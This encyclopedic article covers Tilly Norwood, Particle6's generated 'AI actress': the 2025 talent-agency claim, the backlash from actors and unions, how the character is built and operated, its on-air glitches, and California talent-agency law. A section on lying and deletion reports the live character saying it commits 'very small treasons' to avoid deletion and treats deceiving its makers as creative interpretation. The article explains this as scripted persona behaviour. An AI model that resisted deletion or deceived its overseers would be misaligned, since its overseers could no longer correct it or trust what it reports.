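# Tilly Norwood and the claim that talent agents wanted an AI actor

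## What was announced in Zurich and what followed

Tilly Norwood is a fictional young actress who exists only in computer-generated pictures, video and sound. The London production company Particle6 created the character in 2025 using generative AI, software trained on large collections of existing material to make new text, images, sound or video. Particle6 presents the character as a performer with a career, including an Instagram account, a portfolio and, since July 2026, the lead in a feature film the company is developing. Newspapers usually call the character an "AI actor" or "AI actress", labels that many performers reject.

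Most people first heard of Tilly Norwood in late September 2025. On Saturday 27 September the character's creator, Eline Van der Velden, told an industry conference at the Zurich Film Festival that talent agencies were interested in representing it and that she would name one within months. Talent agents find work for performers and negotiate their contracts for a commission, so an agency that signed the character would put it forward for jobs alongside human clients. Actors objected over the weekend, and by Tuesday the main US performers' union had condemned the idea. Over the following year Van der Velden gave interviews, released a song, announced a film and changed her account of the project's purpose more than once.

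### Van der Velden and her companies

Van der Velden is a Dutch actor, comedian, writer and producer with a master's degree in physics from Imperial College London. She told de Jong (2026), in *Tilly Norwood*, that she enrolled in musical theatre at fourteen, studied physics after school and then went to work as an actress. She appeared in Dutch television dramas and made comedy for the BBC, where her best-known creation was Miss Holland, a parody of beauty standards. So by 2025 she had some practice at making a point through an invented woman, which is relevant to interpreting her later claims about Tilly Norwood.

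Particle6, which she founded in the mid-2010s, describes itself as an "AI-first and AI-hybrid" developer of films and television. In November 2025 she announced that the company would also produce a Dutch documentary series for the History Channel, with a human presenter and AI-made reconstructions of historical scenes.

Two days before the Zurich conference, Advanced Television's *Particle6's Eline van der Velden launching AI talent studio* (2025) reported the launch of Xicoia, a Particle6 offshoot that the company called the "world's first AI talent studio". Xicoia was to be a separate business that would create, manage and monetise "hyperreal digital stars" for films, television, podcasts, TikTok, brand campaigns, video games and direct conversation with fans. According to IBC, a trade publication for the broadcasting industry, Xicoia aimed for more than 40 personas, each with a backstory,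 a voice and a personality. Tilly Norwood was the first. The launch material described a range of commercial products and did not suggest a one-off artwork or a public warning about technology.

### From a sketch in July to a stage in September

The character had debuted two months earlier, on 30 July 2025, when Particle6 released *AI Commissioner*, a two-minute comedy sketch about a television industry that hands its decisions to AI. Software generated every face and voice on screen. Van der Velden gave the story to a British trade paper, and Broadcast International's *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood 'to be the next Scarlett Johansson…'* quoted her on her plans for the character. She wanted it to be the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman, she said; "that's the aim of what we're doing". The comparison was repeated over the next year.

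In the rest of that interview, Van der Velden was trying to persuade producers who were short of money. Her new chief commercial officer, Tom Davidson, formerly of Sony and A+E Networks, spoke of clients wanting the same quality for 25% less. Van der Velden argued that AI freed creative people from the limits of a budget and that the industry only had to change its viewpoint. She predicted that shows made entirely with AI would reach television within twelve months. She also thought the business might be "going back to the 1950s", when performers belonged to the studio, a comparison that probably would not have reassured many actors. With the "next Scarlett Johansson" line, she was telling sceptical buyers that a generated figure could be a star in the ordinary commercial sense, with the drawing power that justifies a film's budget.

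The article also reported that talks were under way to see whether talent agencies wanted to sign the character, and that non-disclosure agreements covered most of the other projects under discussion. The claim about agencies drew little notice in Hollywood when it was published in July, but it caused an uproar in September.

The Zurich Summit is the Zurich Film Festival's conference for people who finance, sell and make films. The festival's *These are our speakers in 2025* (2025) dates it to 27 September 2025 and lists AI among the day's subjects, under the heading "Creativity in the Age of AI". Later reposts of the story wrongly put it in January 2026. Van der Velden presented Xicoia and the character there. She also sat on a panel with Verena Puhm, who ran a Los Angeles studio for Luma AI, a company that makes video-generating software. Diana Lodderhose of Deadline, the Hollywood trade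 publication, interviewed the panel.

PetaPixel's *Tilly Norwood is an AI Actress Seeking Hollywood Representation* (2025) quotes Van der Velden's claims about studios and agencies. She said that in February she had sat in many boardrooms where everyone dismissed the idea, but by May people were saying, "We need to do something with you guys." She and Puhm suggested that media companies were quietly adopting the technology and would soon announce projects. Van der Velden also said that people had at first asked what the character was, and that within a few months she would announce the agency that had taken it on.

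Accounts differ on who said the encouraging words in May. PetaPixel attributes them to "people" in a boardroom, which suggests executives. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Hollywood performers union condemns AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood* (2025), a Reuters report that relied on Variety, attributes them to talent agents. In the first version, Van der Velden reported enthusiasm among companies that buy and make programmes and separately said that an agency deal was coming, whereas in the second, agents themselves were pressing her to act. The fuller quotation favours the first version, though the headlines focused on agents. In the published accounts she named no studio or agency, and several agencies soon said that they would not sign the character.

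The public had seen little of the character at that point. Reuters reported that it officially launched in the July sketch, where it appeared for about 20 seconds in a cast with 15 other generated figures. Michigan Public's *Could 'the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman' be an AI avatar?* (2025), an NPR report, noted that the character's clips showed only monologues to the camera, so nobody could tell whether it could play a scene with anyone else.

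The same claim passed quietly in July but caused an uproar in September. NPR noted the delay but didn't really explain it. Two differences seem important. The July article appeared in a British paper for television executives, while the September one appeared in Deadline, which actors and agents in Los Angeles read. And in July the agencies were a possibility under discussion, whereas in Zurich Van der Velden spoke as if only the announcement remained. Deadline's headline described talent agents as circling the character, and other outlets repeated the framing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) began its report with the character looking for a Hollywood agent "like thousands of actors".

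### The reaction, in order

Actors were the first to respond, mostly on Instagram and in the comments under Deadline's story. According to NewsNation's *AI actress Tilly Norwood's creator defends recent criticism*, they included Melissa Barrera, Kiersey Clemons and Mara Wilson. Barrera, known for the *Scream* films, hoped that every actor whose agent signed the character would leave that agent. Toni Collette and Nicholas Alexander Chavez also objected. Lukas Gage joked that the character had been a nightmare to work with and could not hit its mark.

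Smith (2025) collected a range of objections for Fortune in *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle 'AI actor' Tilly Norwood*. Wilson, who was a child star in *Matilda*, asked why nobody could have hired one of the "hundreds of living young women" whose faces she believed had gone into the composite. Chelsea Edmundson was "not surprised" that the first major AI actor was a young woman whose owners could make her do whatever they wanted. Eiza González called the whole thing "horrific and terrifying" and wished shame on anyone trying to normalise it. Emily Blunt learned of the character while recording a Variety podcast. "Good Lord, we're screwed," she said, and then appealed to the agencies to stop. When her hosts told her that the character was supposed to be the next Scarlett Johansson, Blunt replied that there already was a Scarlett Johansson.

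Barrera and Blunt directed their criticism more at the agents than at Particle6, which probably explains its intensity. A small London company making a synthetic star was a curiosity, but actors pay agents to represent them, and an agent who signed the character would earn commission from a competitor of the agency's own clients.

Van der Velden replied on Sunday 28 September, the day after the panel, with a statement on Instagram that also appeared on the character's account. She wrote that the character was "a piece of art" and not a replacement for a human being. She compared AI to a new paintbrush, and said that animation, puppetry and computer-generated imagery had also opened possibilities without taking anything from live acting. She asked people to judge AI characters as their own genre rather than compare them directly with human actors. She turned off comments on the post.

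This second account of the project responded to the charge that the character would replace human actors, but it is hard to reconcile with the first. Calling the character the next Scarlett Johansson compares it directly with a human actor, and an agency contract would have put it in the same market. She also wrote that the character "sparks conversation", which she counted as evidence of its worth as art, and that idea lasted.

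SAG-AFTRA, the US union of about 160,000 screen actors and other media performers, responded on Tuesday 30 September. Pixelated Geek's *SAG-AFTRA releases statement on Synthetic Performer* (2025) reproduces its statement. The union put the name "Tilly Norwood" in quotation marks and said that Norwood was "not an actor" but a character generated by a computer program trained on performers' work without permission or payment. It added that the character had no life experience or emotion to draw on, and that audiences had shown no interest in computer-generated material.

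The statement ended with a reminder to signatory producers, the companies bound by the union's contracts. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of 'AI Actors' Like Tilly Norwood* reported that they had to give notice and bargain before using a "synthetic performer", roughly a generated figure that stands in for a human one. SAG-AFTRA had won terms on AI from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates with unions for the major US studios and streamers, after a four-month strike that ended in November 2023. Another strike, against video game companies and largely over AI, had ended only two months before Zurich. The union was defending recent, hard-won gains, and it addressed its warning to the studios, which it could hold to a contract, while Particle6, a London company with its own character, was harder to pressure.

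The union's president, Sean Astin, was milder when he spoke to NPR. He said that people would always try to create new things and called it "an exciting environment", but said that nothing would replace a human being. Whoopi Goldberg said "Bring it on" on the television programme *The View*, arguing that generated faces and bodies did not yet move as people do, though she said they might in two or three years.

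Equity, the British performers' union, and its Canadian counterpart ACTRA also condemned the character. Briony Monroe, a Scottish actress, soon consulted Equity, alleging that the character copied her face and mannerisms.

The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort* called the Zurich debut "little more than a publicity stunt". The site assumed that Van der Velden had wanted the resulting fuss when she teased an agency announcement, but said the union was still right to respond because such characters affect working people.

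### A year of changing explanations

In October Van der Velden responded to a question about a £120,000 grant that the British Film Institute had awarded Particle6. She said that none of it had gone into the character, which Xicoia had funded itself. In November she told Deadline that she planned 40 more "very diverse" characters to fill out a fictional universe around the first. The backlash had evidently not changed the business plan Xicoia announced in September.

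In December 2025, Tilly Norwood's creator told the Associated Press in a video interview that she had "underestimated the effect" the character would have, according to TheWrap's *Tilly Norwood Creator Says She 'Underestimated' AI Actress' Impact*. She said that, as an artist, she had been trying to show the world how far the technology had come. She said she did not intend the character to take jobs from real actors, and that her company had turned down "any roles in the traditional film and TV industry". She also said she was hiring and wanted comedy writers and production coordinators from that industry.

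All this answered the fear about jobs. Taken literally, it is a real concession, because in July Van der Velden had spoken of talks that could put the character into films. But outsiders cannot easily check the claim, since refusing roles implies that somebody offered them, and she did not identify who.

The character returned in March 2026 with a song, *Take the Lead*, and a music video that responded directly to the critics. The lyrics include the line "I'm just a tool, but I've got life." A notice in the video credited 18 "real humans", including an actor. That actor was Van der Velden, who played the character through performance capture, which records a person's movements and expressions to drive a digital figure.

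She told TheWrap that month that the character "shouldn't be taken too seriously" and existed to start a discussion and raise awareness of the technology. The reporter concluded that she had "changed her tune". She said she also had a private motive: as a former actor, she had wanted to play many parts through the character without the burdens of fame. She found it ironic that she had ended up doing the interviews herself. She had received death threats, which she called a low point. She proposed that human actors still give the performance while software supplies a "digital twin", a generated version of the actor in full costume and lighting.

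In her account, a human does the acting and the character is more like a mask than a rival. This addresses the union's complaint that the character had no experience or emotion behind it. But TheWrap noted that performance capture was a recent addition to generative video, so her description fits the character of March 2026 better than the one in the original sketch. She also said in the same interview that Hollywood directors were "working" with the character and that the public would see it act within a couple of months.

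Particle6 made the next large announcement on 6 July 2026, when it said that it had begun developing *Misaligned*, a feature film with the character in the lead. Van der Velden promised that "art will be imitating life", according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt eerste filmrol in Misaligned* (2026) described a comedy-drama, and Particle6 spoke of a coming-of-age story "infused with existential AI chaos", set in a world called the Tillyverse. The studio was putting a character it owns into its own film, though headlines called this a first film role, which makes it sound like casting. For the same reason the announcement did not strictly break the December promise, since *Misaligned* is not a production of the traditional industry and took no part away from an actor who might have auditioned for it.

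Van der Velden held to that distinction. On 26 September 2026, nearly a year after the panel, Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026) reported that the character had received a huge number of offers for possible roles over the past year, and that Van der Velden was keeping it out of traditional films.

By then the project had a third official purpose. The character's website, Particle6's *Tilly Norwood*, carries a statement that the company wrote in the character's voice, on a page that also sells Tilly and anti-Tilly hats for £18 each. The statement calls the character "an awareness project" and says it was made because people who build AI and people who make films had stopped understanding each other, and because nobody would have read another report on the subject. It describes the message of 2025 as "look what this can do" and that of 2026 as "look what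 this needs". It lists those needs as regulation that keeps pace with the tools, cooperation between countries, and rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. Consent and credit had been among the main complaints of actors and their unions a year earlier, so Particle6 had in effect adopted part of its critics' case.

The website also says that getting people to talk about AI "was the entire point". This claim has some support. The first sketch was a satire on AI in television, Van der Velden had a record of satire, and within a day of the panel she was praising the character for sparking conversation. In July 2025 she had already spoken of changing people's viewpoint. But the viewpoint she wanted to change then was the industry's reluctance to use AI, and when Broadcast International raised training data, she left that dispute to technology companies and rights holders. A call for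 rules on consent is very different. The Xicoia launch, with its portfolio of stars to monetise, also fits poorly with an awareness project. More likely, she set out to create both a commercial star and a talking point, found that the talking point was what succeeded, and came to describe starting a conversation as the purpose of the whole project.

The commercial work has still continued. The site lists *Misaligned* and a short film, *Architectrix*, as in development, and offers the character for appearances, including keynotes. In November 2026 the character appeared on stage at Web Summit, the technology conference in Lisbon. *"Assustadora" ou "uma nova forma de contar histórias"?* (Sanlez, 2026), in the Portuguese newspaper Observador, reports that Van der Velden answered her critics there by calling the character another way of telling stories. Her answer is closer to the Instagram statement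 of September 2025 than to the website's appeal for regulation.

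## How the character is made and operated

Two systems produce Tilly Norwood. One makes finished videos, and people choose and correct every shot before release. The other is used for live conversations, in which an animated face answers questions aloud. The systems rely on different software and fail in different ways, but audiences can easily mistake them for one because they share a face and backstory.

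*An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 1)*, Brodesser-Akner's (2026) profile for the New York Times Magazine, describes three modes of operating the character. In the generative mode, an operator types a description of a scene and software produces the character's appearance, movement and voice. In the digital-twin mode, a human acts and software lays the character over the performance. Both modes produce footage for an editor to finish. The interactive mode runs live. IBM's newsletter article *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026) also distinguishes the film character from the one fans meet at promotional appearances, and says the trick is to make people believe there is only one Tilly.

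Particle6 has been fairly open about which products it uses and much less so about how it combines them. It published a full list of software for its first sketch but, according to IBM, had not disclosed the tools for *Misaligned* by July 2026.

### Designing a face and a name

Van der Velden first saw generated video at a London conference in 2024, Brodesser-Akner reports, and decided that a named actress would show her industry what the software could do. She began with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, telling it that she was its "human counterpart" and that the two of them would make the most famous actress together. Early on, she asked for symmetrical features, clear skin, green eyes and long hair. One result looked like anime and another like a character from a fantasy video game, so she changed the wording. She later specified dark hair and brown eyes, and in other prompts asked for realistic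 pores or a physique that several cultures would consider fit.

Image generators usually learn by removing random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by the text description. Van der Velden gave a rough version of this explanation in an interview with Priestley, in *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*. The noise is normally different each time, so the same words produce a different woman, and designing a face this way mostly means sorting through candidates. Many of Van der Velden's candidates were unusable. Some had three legs, six fingers or a second head, many were half-dressed, and others were too perfect to pass for a real person. Her team found that simple prompts worked better than complicated ones.

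The face took about 2,000 attempts. That number appears in nearly every interview, but the unit varies. Brodesser-Akner writes of tries, while Van der Velden speaks of photos in The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood's Creator* and of iterations elsewhere. All these figures seem to come from Van der Velden. Generators often return several pictures for one prompt, so 2,000 photos could mean a few hundred rounds of rewriting the prompt. That is still a lot of work, but most of it is choosing and rejecting pictures rather than drawing.

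Van der Velden told de Jong that the software first suggested the name Nova Lux, which she disliked. She wanted an English name that nobody else was using, considered Tilly Warner, and kept searching on Google until she reached Tilly Norwood. Her editor thought it was terrible. Van der Velden announced the name to her staff on 6 March 2025, minutes after asking for one last change to the picture, which was to add freckles. However, a real Natalie "Tilly" Norwood later appeared in an advertisement with the actor Ryan Reynolds.

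Work on the character's backstory and manner then took months. Eastern Eye's *Tilly Norwood Makes Journalist Answer Her Questions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a team spent eight months on the whole job.

### From a still picture to a sketch

If the operator describes the same woman to an image generator twice, the software will produce a slightly different face the second time. That does not work in a film, where the audience has to recognise a character from one shot to the next. Operators usually solve this by uploading the chosen picture as a reference image and asking for the same person from another angle, in other clothes or in another room. Van der Velden told Priestley that anyone could use this technique by loading a picture of the character into Veo 3, Google's video generator, although she regards the picture as protected by copyright.

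For its illustrations, The New York Times Magazine repeatedly prompted ChatGPT for pictures of a young woman in specified poses, then sent the results to Particle6, which adjusted them until they looked like Tilly Norwood. The magazine does not explain in its note how Particle6 did this.

For *AI Commissioner*, the two-minute sketch of July 2025, Broadcast International printed the software and the job each item did:

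| Job | Software |
|---|---|
| Writing and polishing the script | ChatGPT |
| Still pictures of the characters | Imagen 4 |
| Variations on characters and settings | Runway and Flux |
| Turning stills into moving shots | Seedance |
| Creating characters and voices, from text or from a given frame | Veo 3 |
| Copying and repairing voices | ElevenLabs |
| Repairing sound | Adobe Podcast |
| Editing and colour | Premiere Pro |
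| Raising the resolution of stills | Topaz Bloom |
| Raising the resolution of video | Topaz Video AI |

The company counts ten tools, treating Runway and Flux as one. Premiere Pro is an ordinary editing program that many human productions use too.

Van der Velden treated ChatGPT as a writing partner. She briefed it on the topics, the audience and what people in television find funny about their own business, then accepted its ideas or sent them back. She also collected comments from other people and kept revising. The usual summary, "script by ChatGPT", is accurate about the drafting but omits that Van der Velden, an experienced comedy writer, decided what to keep.

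Van der Velden then divided the lines among the characters and wrote prompts for how each should speak. In one line, the narrator asks whether the character can cry on Graham Norton's chat show. The software first stressed the wrong word, and she wanted more doubt in the voice, so she had to describe the emotion well enough to change the next attempt. She compared this to instructing an actor. The comparison is fair for her own part, but an actor given a note can adjust one word and keep the rest of the performance, whereas a video generator typically makes the whole clip again.

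To turn a still into video, a generator usually uses the picture as the opening frame and produces frames that could plausibly follow it and fit the written instruction. Veo 3 probably matched the lips to the words by generating the speech and mouth movements together, since the list credits it with both characters and voices and includes no separate program for lip movement. A character's voice, like its face, can change between clips, so ElevenLabs, which the list credits with "voice copies", was probably then used to keep the voice the same throughout. Particle6 has not said whether it worked in this order.

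Unlike in an ordinary production, nobody has to call the cast back to change a line during editing. Van der Velden said that if a line in finished footage did not work, she could change it completely and generate the shot again. She estimated that the sketch, which had almost 20 characters at one stage, took her about a month.

### Putting a human performance underneath

Prompting gives the operator limited control over acting. "You might get lucky," Van der Velden told Priestley, and you might not. In CBS News' *There's a new face in Hollywood, generated by AI*, Van der Velden said early tests of the character showing emotion were not up to her standards at all. The results had improved by spring 2026. For *An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 2)*, Brodesser-Akner (2026) asked the generative version to enact a breakup and had four takes within four seconds. She thought most were passable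 and none were great.

The company's answer to this problem was to add a human actor. Van der Velden acts in front of cameras, without the sensors worn in traditional Hollywood performance capture or the green screen often used with it. Software that transfers a performance to a character usually estimates the position of the actor's head, limbs, eyes and mouth in each frame, then generates new frames with the character in the same positions. CBS News watched a different company, Kartel.ai of Beverly Hills, do something similar for a mock coffee advertisement. An engineer generated a reporter's face from her Instagram photographs, with her permission, and placed it in invented settings. He then filmed movements on an iPhone and had the generated figure reproduce them. Particle6's process is probably similar, but Kartel's demonstration is evidence only about the technique in general.

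For *Take the Lead*, a song and video released in March 2026, Van der Velden fed an essay she had written for Variety into ChatGPT to get a pop song in the style of musical theatre. Particle6 said in its press release that it generated the song with Suno, a music generator, and made the video with "readily available AI tools" and its own creative process. The day after the release, the company posted a clip showing the character singing in the top half and Van der Velden acting out the same performance below. So the voice came from Suno, the gestures came from Van der Velden, and software generated the face and body.

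The 18 people's roles, listed on Creativepool, a site where agencies display their work, include a director, a production designer, a costume designer, a comedy writer and an editor, as well as a "creative prompter" and a "creative technologist". Most of these are familiar film jobs, which is what Particle6 wanted the credit to show. It is hard to tell from the credit how many days each person worked, or what a costume designer does when there are no physical costumes. Presumably the designer decides what to ask for in the prompts and which results look right.

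Particle6 has also tried the method on drama. Brodesser-Akner reports that a film director whose work has grossed at least $250 million came to London and shot scenes for a pilot with the character. The director spoke to Brodesser-Akner only on condition of anonymity. The company generated two more actors for the pilot and hired a director of photography, a costume designer and a composer. Van der Velden played Tilly Norwood through capture. The director thought she was quite a good actor and took notes well, but Brodesser-Akner never saw the scenes.

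A feature film makes the existing problem of keeping the character consistent much worse. IBM expects *Misaligned* to mix fully generated scenes with captured ones, and different software may make different parts of the performance. Viewers would have to accept the results as one woman for 90 minutes or more. IBM suggests that the makers would need a reliable record of which model generated which shot. IBM sells AI products, so it has some interest in such problems, but this one is real because a small change in the face that goes unnoticed in a two-minute sketch could become distracting over a whole film.

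### How the live version answers a question

In spring 2026 Brodesser-Akner interviewed the live version on a laptop at a private club in London, with Van der Velden beside her. She reports that ElevenLabs provided the voice, ChatGPT provided the "brain", and Tavus, which makes software for face-to-face conversation with machines, combined them so that the character appeared to be talking to her.

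Systems of this type usually work in a loop. The laptop's microphone picks up a question, speech-recognition software turns it into text, and the camera supplies pictures of the user. The text and pictures go to a language model, along with the conversation so far and written instructions about who Tilly Norwood is. The model, a program that continues a text with what is likely to come next, writes a reply. A speech generator reads the reply aloud, a video generator moves the face to match the sound, and the system waits for the next question. Only the suppliers' names and a few details are public, so Particle6 may have merged or rearranged some of these steps.

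On the first day of the interview, the character's head swelled for about a second after each question, and a long pause followed. That night Mark Whelan, who runs strategy and operations at Particle6, read the transcript, adjusted the prompts and asked ChatGPT how to make the character seem "a more natural human being". The next day the head no longer swelled and the pauses were shorter. Prompts control only what the character says, so someone had probably also changed the software that draws the face, or at least its settings.

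The camera accounts for some of the character's most striking responses. At Web Summit in November 2026, the live version greeted a Fortune journalist by describing his pink shirt and suit, and correctly guessed where he was. Van der Velden said afterwards that nobody had told it the location, and Edwards (2026), in *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, concluded that it had apparently recognised the conference logo behind him. In September, a reporter had found that the character identified her exact age and the part of the United States she came from within a minute, she wrote in CBS News' *Why my interview with AI actor Tilly Norwood creeped me out* (2026), and it was not clear how. A model can estimate age from a face and region from an accent, but getting an exact age this way would take luck. The company knew who was coming to interview its character, so the prompt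 may have included a briefing, or the character may have searched the web.

At its launch in September 2025, Xicoia said it was building its characters on DeepFame, which Broadcast International described as a proprietary "avatar personality engine" developed by Particle6. Brodesser-Akner's account of the working parts lists other companies' products, and Van der Velden says the character runs equally well on any major language model. DeepFame may therefore be the company's name for its instructions, safety rules and connecting software, which would still be proprietary. Without a technical description, it is hard to conclude that the company built its own AI model, although the name suggests it did.

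### A personality in fifteen pages

The personality is a persona prompt, the written instructions that tell a language model which character to play and how to behave. Edwards reports that it runs to 15 pages and that Van der Velden perfected it after thousands of tries. Both Edwards and Van der Velden say she "coded" the character, but a persona prompt is mostly ordinary prose and normally leaves the underlying model unchanged. The system supplies the prompt with each conversation, and the model produces replies that fit it. This is why the character can move from one company's model to another's.

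Van der Velden told Edwards that the team had given the character "a warm and engaging personality", and that its compliment about her own hair came from that general instruction rather than from a rule to flatter her. She told Priestley that guardrails keep it off certain topics. Webb reports in *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood* that Particle6 employs a "head of character".

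The character's temperament has changed with the wording. In the first interview at the London club it was sharp, remarking that journalists "ask for honesty, then flinch when it arrives". The next day, after Whelan's revision, it told Brodesser-Akner that it liked her, and by November it was complimenting people. Van der Velden likes to compare building the "brain" to raising a child, giving it good values and then letting it out into the world. The comparison is limited because editing a document can change the character's personality overnight.

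### What went wrong in the autumn of 2026

The schedule of a broadcasting conference in Amsterdam, IBC's *Disrupt, Innovate, Create* (2026), listed the live version as a speaker beside Van der Velden on 11 September 2026, with the job title "AI Superstar". A virtual press conference followed on 14 September. HuffPost Greece (2026) reported that the character answered questions easily in French, Italian and German, but refused to improvise when asked.

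That refusal is awkward for something its owners call an actor. It is also strange, because nobody writes the character's interview answers in advance, so in one sense it improvises all the time. A language model can easily invent a scene. More likely, the prompt or a guardrail steered it away from an open-ended request in front of journalists, or the reply fitted the character's teasing persona. The live face may also have been an obstacle, since software made for conversation usually shows a head and shoulders looking at the camera and may have no way to act out a scene. The character's acting comes from the system that makes finished videos, and the live system does not appear to have that ability.

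The most public failure came that Friday on the talk show *Piers Morgan Uncensored*, where the character was promoting *Misaligned*. Another guest, the actor Tom Conti, asked whether the film's other performers were human or AI-generated. The character began a vague answer in English and switched to Cantonese mid-sentence, according to The News International's *AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood's interview takes bizarre turn* (2026). Morgan and Conti were confused and amused, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood has 'a little hiccup', speaks Cantonese during interview* (2026). By Monday the clip had gone viral, and Euronews' *AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood suffers embarrassing glitch during now-viral interview* (2026) called the glitch embarrassing.

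The cause can only be inferred, but the fluent French on Monday and the unwanted Cantonese on Friday probably both arose because general-purpose language models learn many languages at once. *HKCanto-Eval* (2025), a test of such models' Cantonese, notes that GPT-4 and Gemini can understand the language and respond in it, so nobody at Particle6 had to add it. If the system had mistaken Conti's question for Cantonese, it would probably have answered in Cantonese from the first word. The switch in mid-sentence suggests that the fault arose later, while the software was composing the reply or reading it aloud. Restricting the output to English might have prevented the slip, but it would also have removed the character's French, Italian and German.

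In Lisbon two months later, the problem was not the character's language but that some of its replies made no sense. When told that another journalist had come to interview it, the character offered "a very good read of a person in their grave". When asked whether it could see its visitors over a poor connection, it replied "Loud and clear!", as if the question had been about hearing. Edwards called its habit of confidently talking gibberish the second most disconcerting thing about it, after its eyesight. Such answers could result from a badly transcribed question or poor output from the model. In either case, the voice and face deliver nonsense as confidently as a good reply, because the parts that generate them cannot assess whether the words make sense.

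### The remarks about lying and deletion

Edwards also asked whether the character worried about deletion. It said it did not, since it was a pile of software, and added that it was too funny to delete. Pressed on how it would avoid deletion, it claimed to be already practising "very small treasons", such as giving answers nobody had approved. It said its makers took these for a bug and that it was "getting really good at being a bug". It conceded that it was probably not allowed to deceive the people it works with, but preferred to call this a creative interpretation of the truth.

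Van der Velden told Edwards that she wrote an "affinity with a little lie or a tiny deception" into the character's prompt, and that it was "not something [Tilly] developed independently". Without that context, the character's words sound like a machine admitting to a plan. Van der Velden added that the character keeps to its guardrails.

There are good reasons to believe her, even though she has a product to defend and the prompt is not public. Asking how the character would avoid deletion presupposed that it would try, and a model told to play someone witty and slightly dishonest has an obvious way to answer. The lines also suit *Misaligned*, the film the character was promoting. In IBM's summary, a rogue bot persuades Tilly to drop her guardrails and develop ambitions of her own.

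The best evidence against taking the character's remark about treasons literally is that it said the opposite in the spring. When Brodesser-Akner asked whether it planned to murder everyone, it said that it generated words and had no body, private agency or "secret goals", and that the greater danger came from people who build systems badly or give them too much autonomy. That answer is more sensible, but neither answer shows how the system works. A model produced both for a role, under different versions of the instructions. An interview cannot establish whether the system really gives unapproved answers on purpose; someone would have to examine its records and test its behaviour under controlled conditions.

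### The promise that it would think for itself

Particle6 promised early on that the character would act independently. When Xicoia launched, IBC quoted Van der Velden on synthetic stars that never tire, never age "and can interact with fans". In November 2025 The Ankler's interviewer asked her on stage in Lisbon whether the character would be able to think and act on its own within a year. "She will, yes," Van der Velden replied, and suggested that the interviewer might be sitting there with Tilly next time. She told de Jong that Truth Terminal, an autonomous chatbot tied to the market in joke cryptocurrencies, was one of her inspirations. By May 2026 she was saying that the character might one day choose its own agencies and roles, and could in theory audition by itself, though the system was not yet fully tuned or approved.

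As predicted, the character appeared on stage, in Lisbon in November 2026. It could see and hear, hold an unscripted conversation and switch languages, though some of the switches were unintended. This was a considerable advance on the prepared clips that were all the public had seen a year earlier. But thinking and acting on its own would require more, such as forming aims, deciding what to work on or turning down a part because it disliked the script. The character did say in Lisbon that it refuses roles that would replace real actors, but that is Particle6's own policy. An instruction to be playful with interviewers would have been enough to make it question the journalist interviewing it, as it did in September.

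Van der Velden has also described the arrangement more modestly. "I'm in control of what Tilly does," she told Webb in an interview about the interactive version she was then preparing for the stage.

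## What a talent agent does and whether any wanted the character

Van der Velden's control over the character complicates the claim she made in Zurich. An agent works for a client who can accept or turn down a job, and Tilly Norwood's agent could only have worked for Van der Velden or one of her companies. An agency that "signed Tilly Norwood" would in practice have signed a production company that owned a character. Agencies sometimes take on such clients, but the work is different from representing an actor.

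### What an agent does for an actor

An agent who finds an actor work in Hollywood customarily takes 10% of the pay, so a client who doesn't work brings in nothing.

California, where much of the American film business is based, regulates agents under its Talent Agencies Act. Legislators passed an early version in 1913 to stop employers from posing as employment counsellors. *Laws Relating to Talent Agencies* (California Department of Industrial Relations, 2009) defines a talent agency as a person or company in the business of "procuring, offering, promising, or attempting to procure employment or engagements" for artists. The department's current licensing page, *How to Obtain a Talent Agency License*, has the same definition. An agent, then, is someone who looks for work on another person's behalf. Agencies may also advise clients on their careers, but advice alone does not require a licence.

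The Act does not set a commission rate, as the law firm Romano Law points out, but an agency must file its fees with the state's Labor Commissioner and get its standard contract approved. It must also deposit a $50,000 bond, which can compensate clients the agency has cheated.

In return, the regulations require the agency's contract to promise "all reasonable efforts" to find the artist work. If four months pass without a job or a genuine offer, either side may end the contract, provided the artist was available throughout. The agency must put money it collects for an artist into a trust account and normally pay it to the artist, less the commission, within 30 days. It may not charge for registration or photographs, split its fee with an employer, send an artist to a workplace it could have learned was unsafe, or send one to a workplace where there is a strike without warning them. Under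 general legal principles, an agent also owes the client loyalty, so it matters who else the agency represents.

Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with representation. A personal manager guides a performer's whole career and usually has fewer clients than an agent. In California, a manager who seeks acting jobs for a client needs an agency licence, although an unlicensed manager may help negotiate an employment contract if a licensed agency asks. In brand licensing, the owner of a name or image lets another company use it for a fee but keeps ownership. In a sale of rights, ownership passes to the buyer. A human actor can license her image but cannot sell herself, whereas Particle6 could license Tilly Norwood or sell the character outright without an agent.

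### Who the client would be

The character cannot sign a contract, spend a wage or fire an agent. Under the Act, "artists" include actors, directors, writers and other "persons rendering professional services" in entertainment, and "person" covers companies. Read literally, this might make Particle6 an artist when it supplies a performance for somebody else's film. The character itself could not be an artist under the Act, because it is not a person or a company. If Particle6 only licensed the character's image, there might be no employment for an agent to procure, and most of the protections above would not apply to anyone.

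Briefly's *Tilly Norwood is a gen AI psyop* reproduces a passage from The Verge that described agencies considering whether to take on Norwood "(and by extension, Xicoia)" as clients. Xicoia, the company that owned Norwood, already managed its characters. Unlike human stars, they could not dismiss a manager who gave bad advice. When Xicoia launched, Broadcast International quoted Van der Velden calling the characters "living, performing IP" (intellectual property). She wanted the company to shape and own the new category of "AI-powered celebrity IP".

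An agency could still have helped the company. Agents know which productions are looking for a lead and what other buyers have paid, and a large agency can pair a character with a writer and a director it already represents. For a small London company with one two-minute sketch to show, the agency's reputation would probably have helped as much as its contacts. If a major Hollywood agency had signed the character, buyers would have had some reason to take seriously the claim that it was the next Scarlett Johansson.

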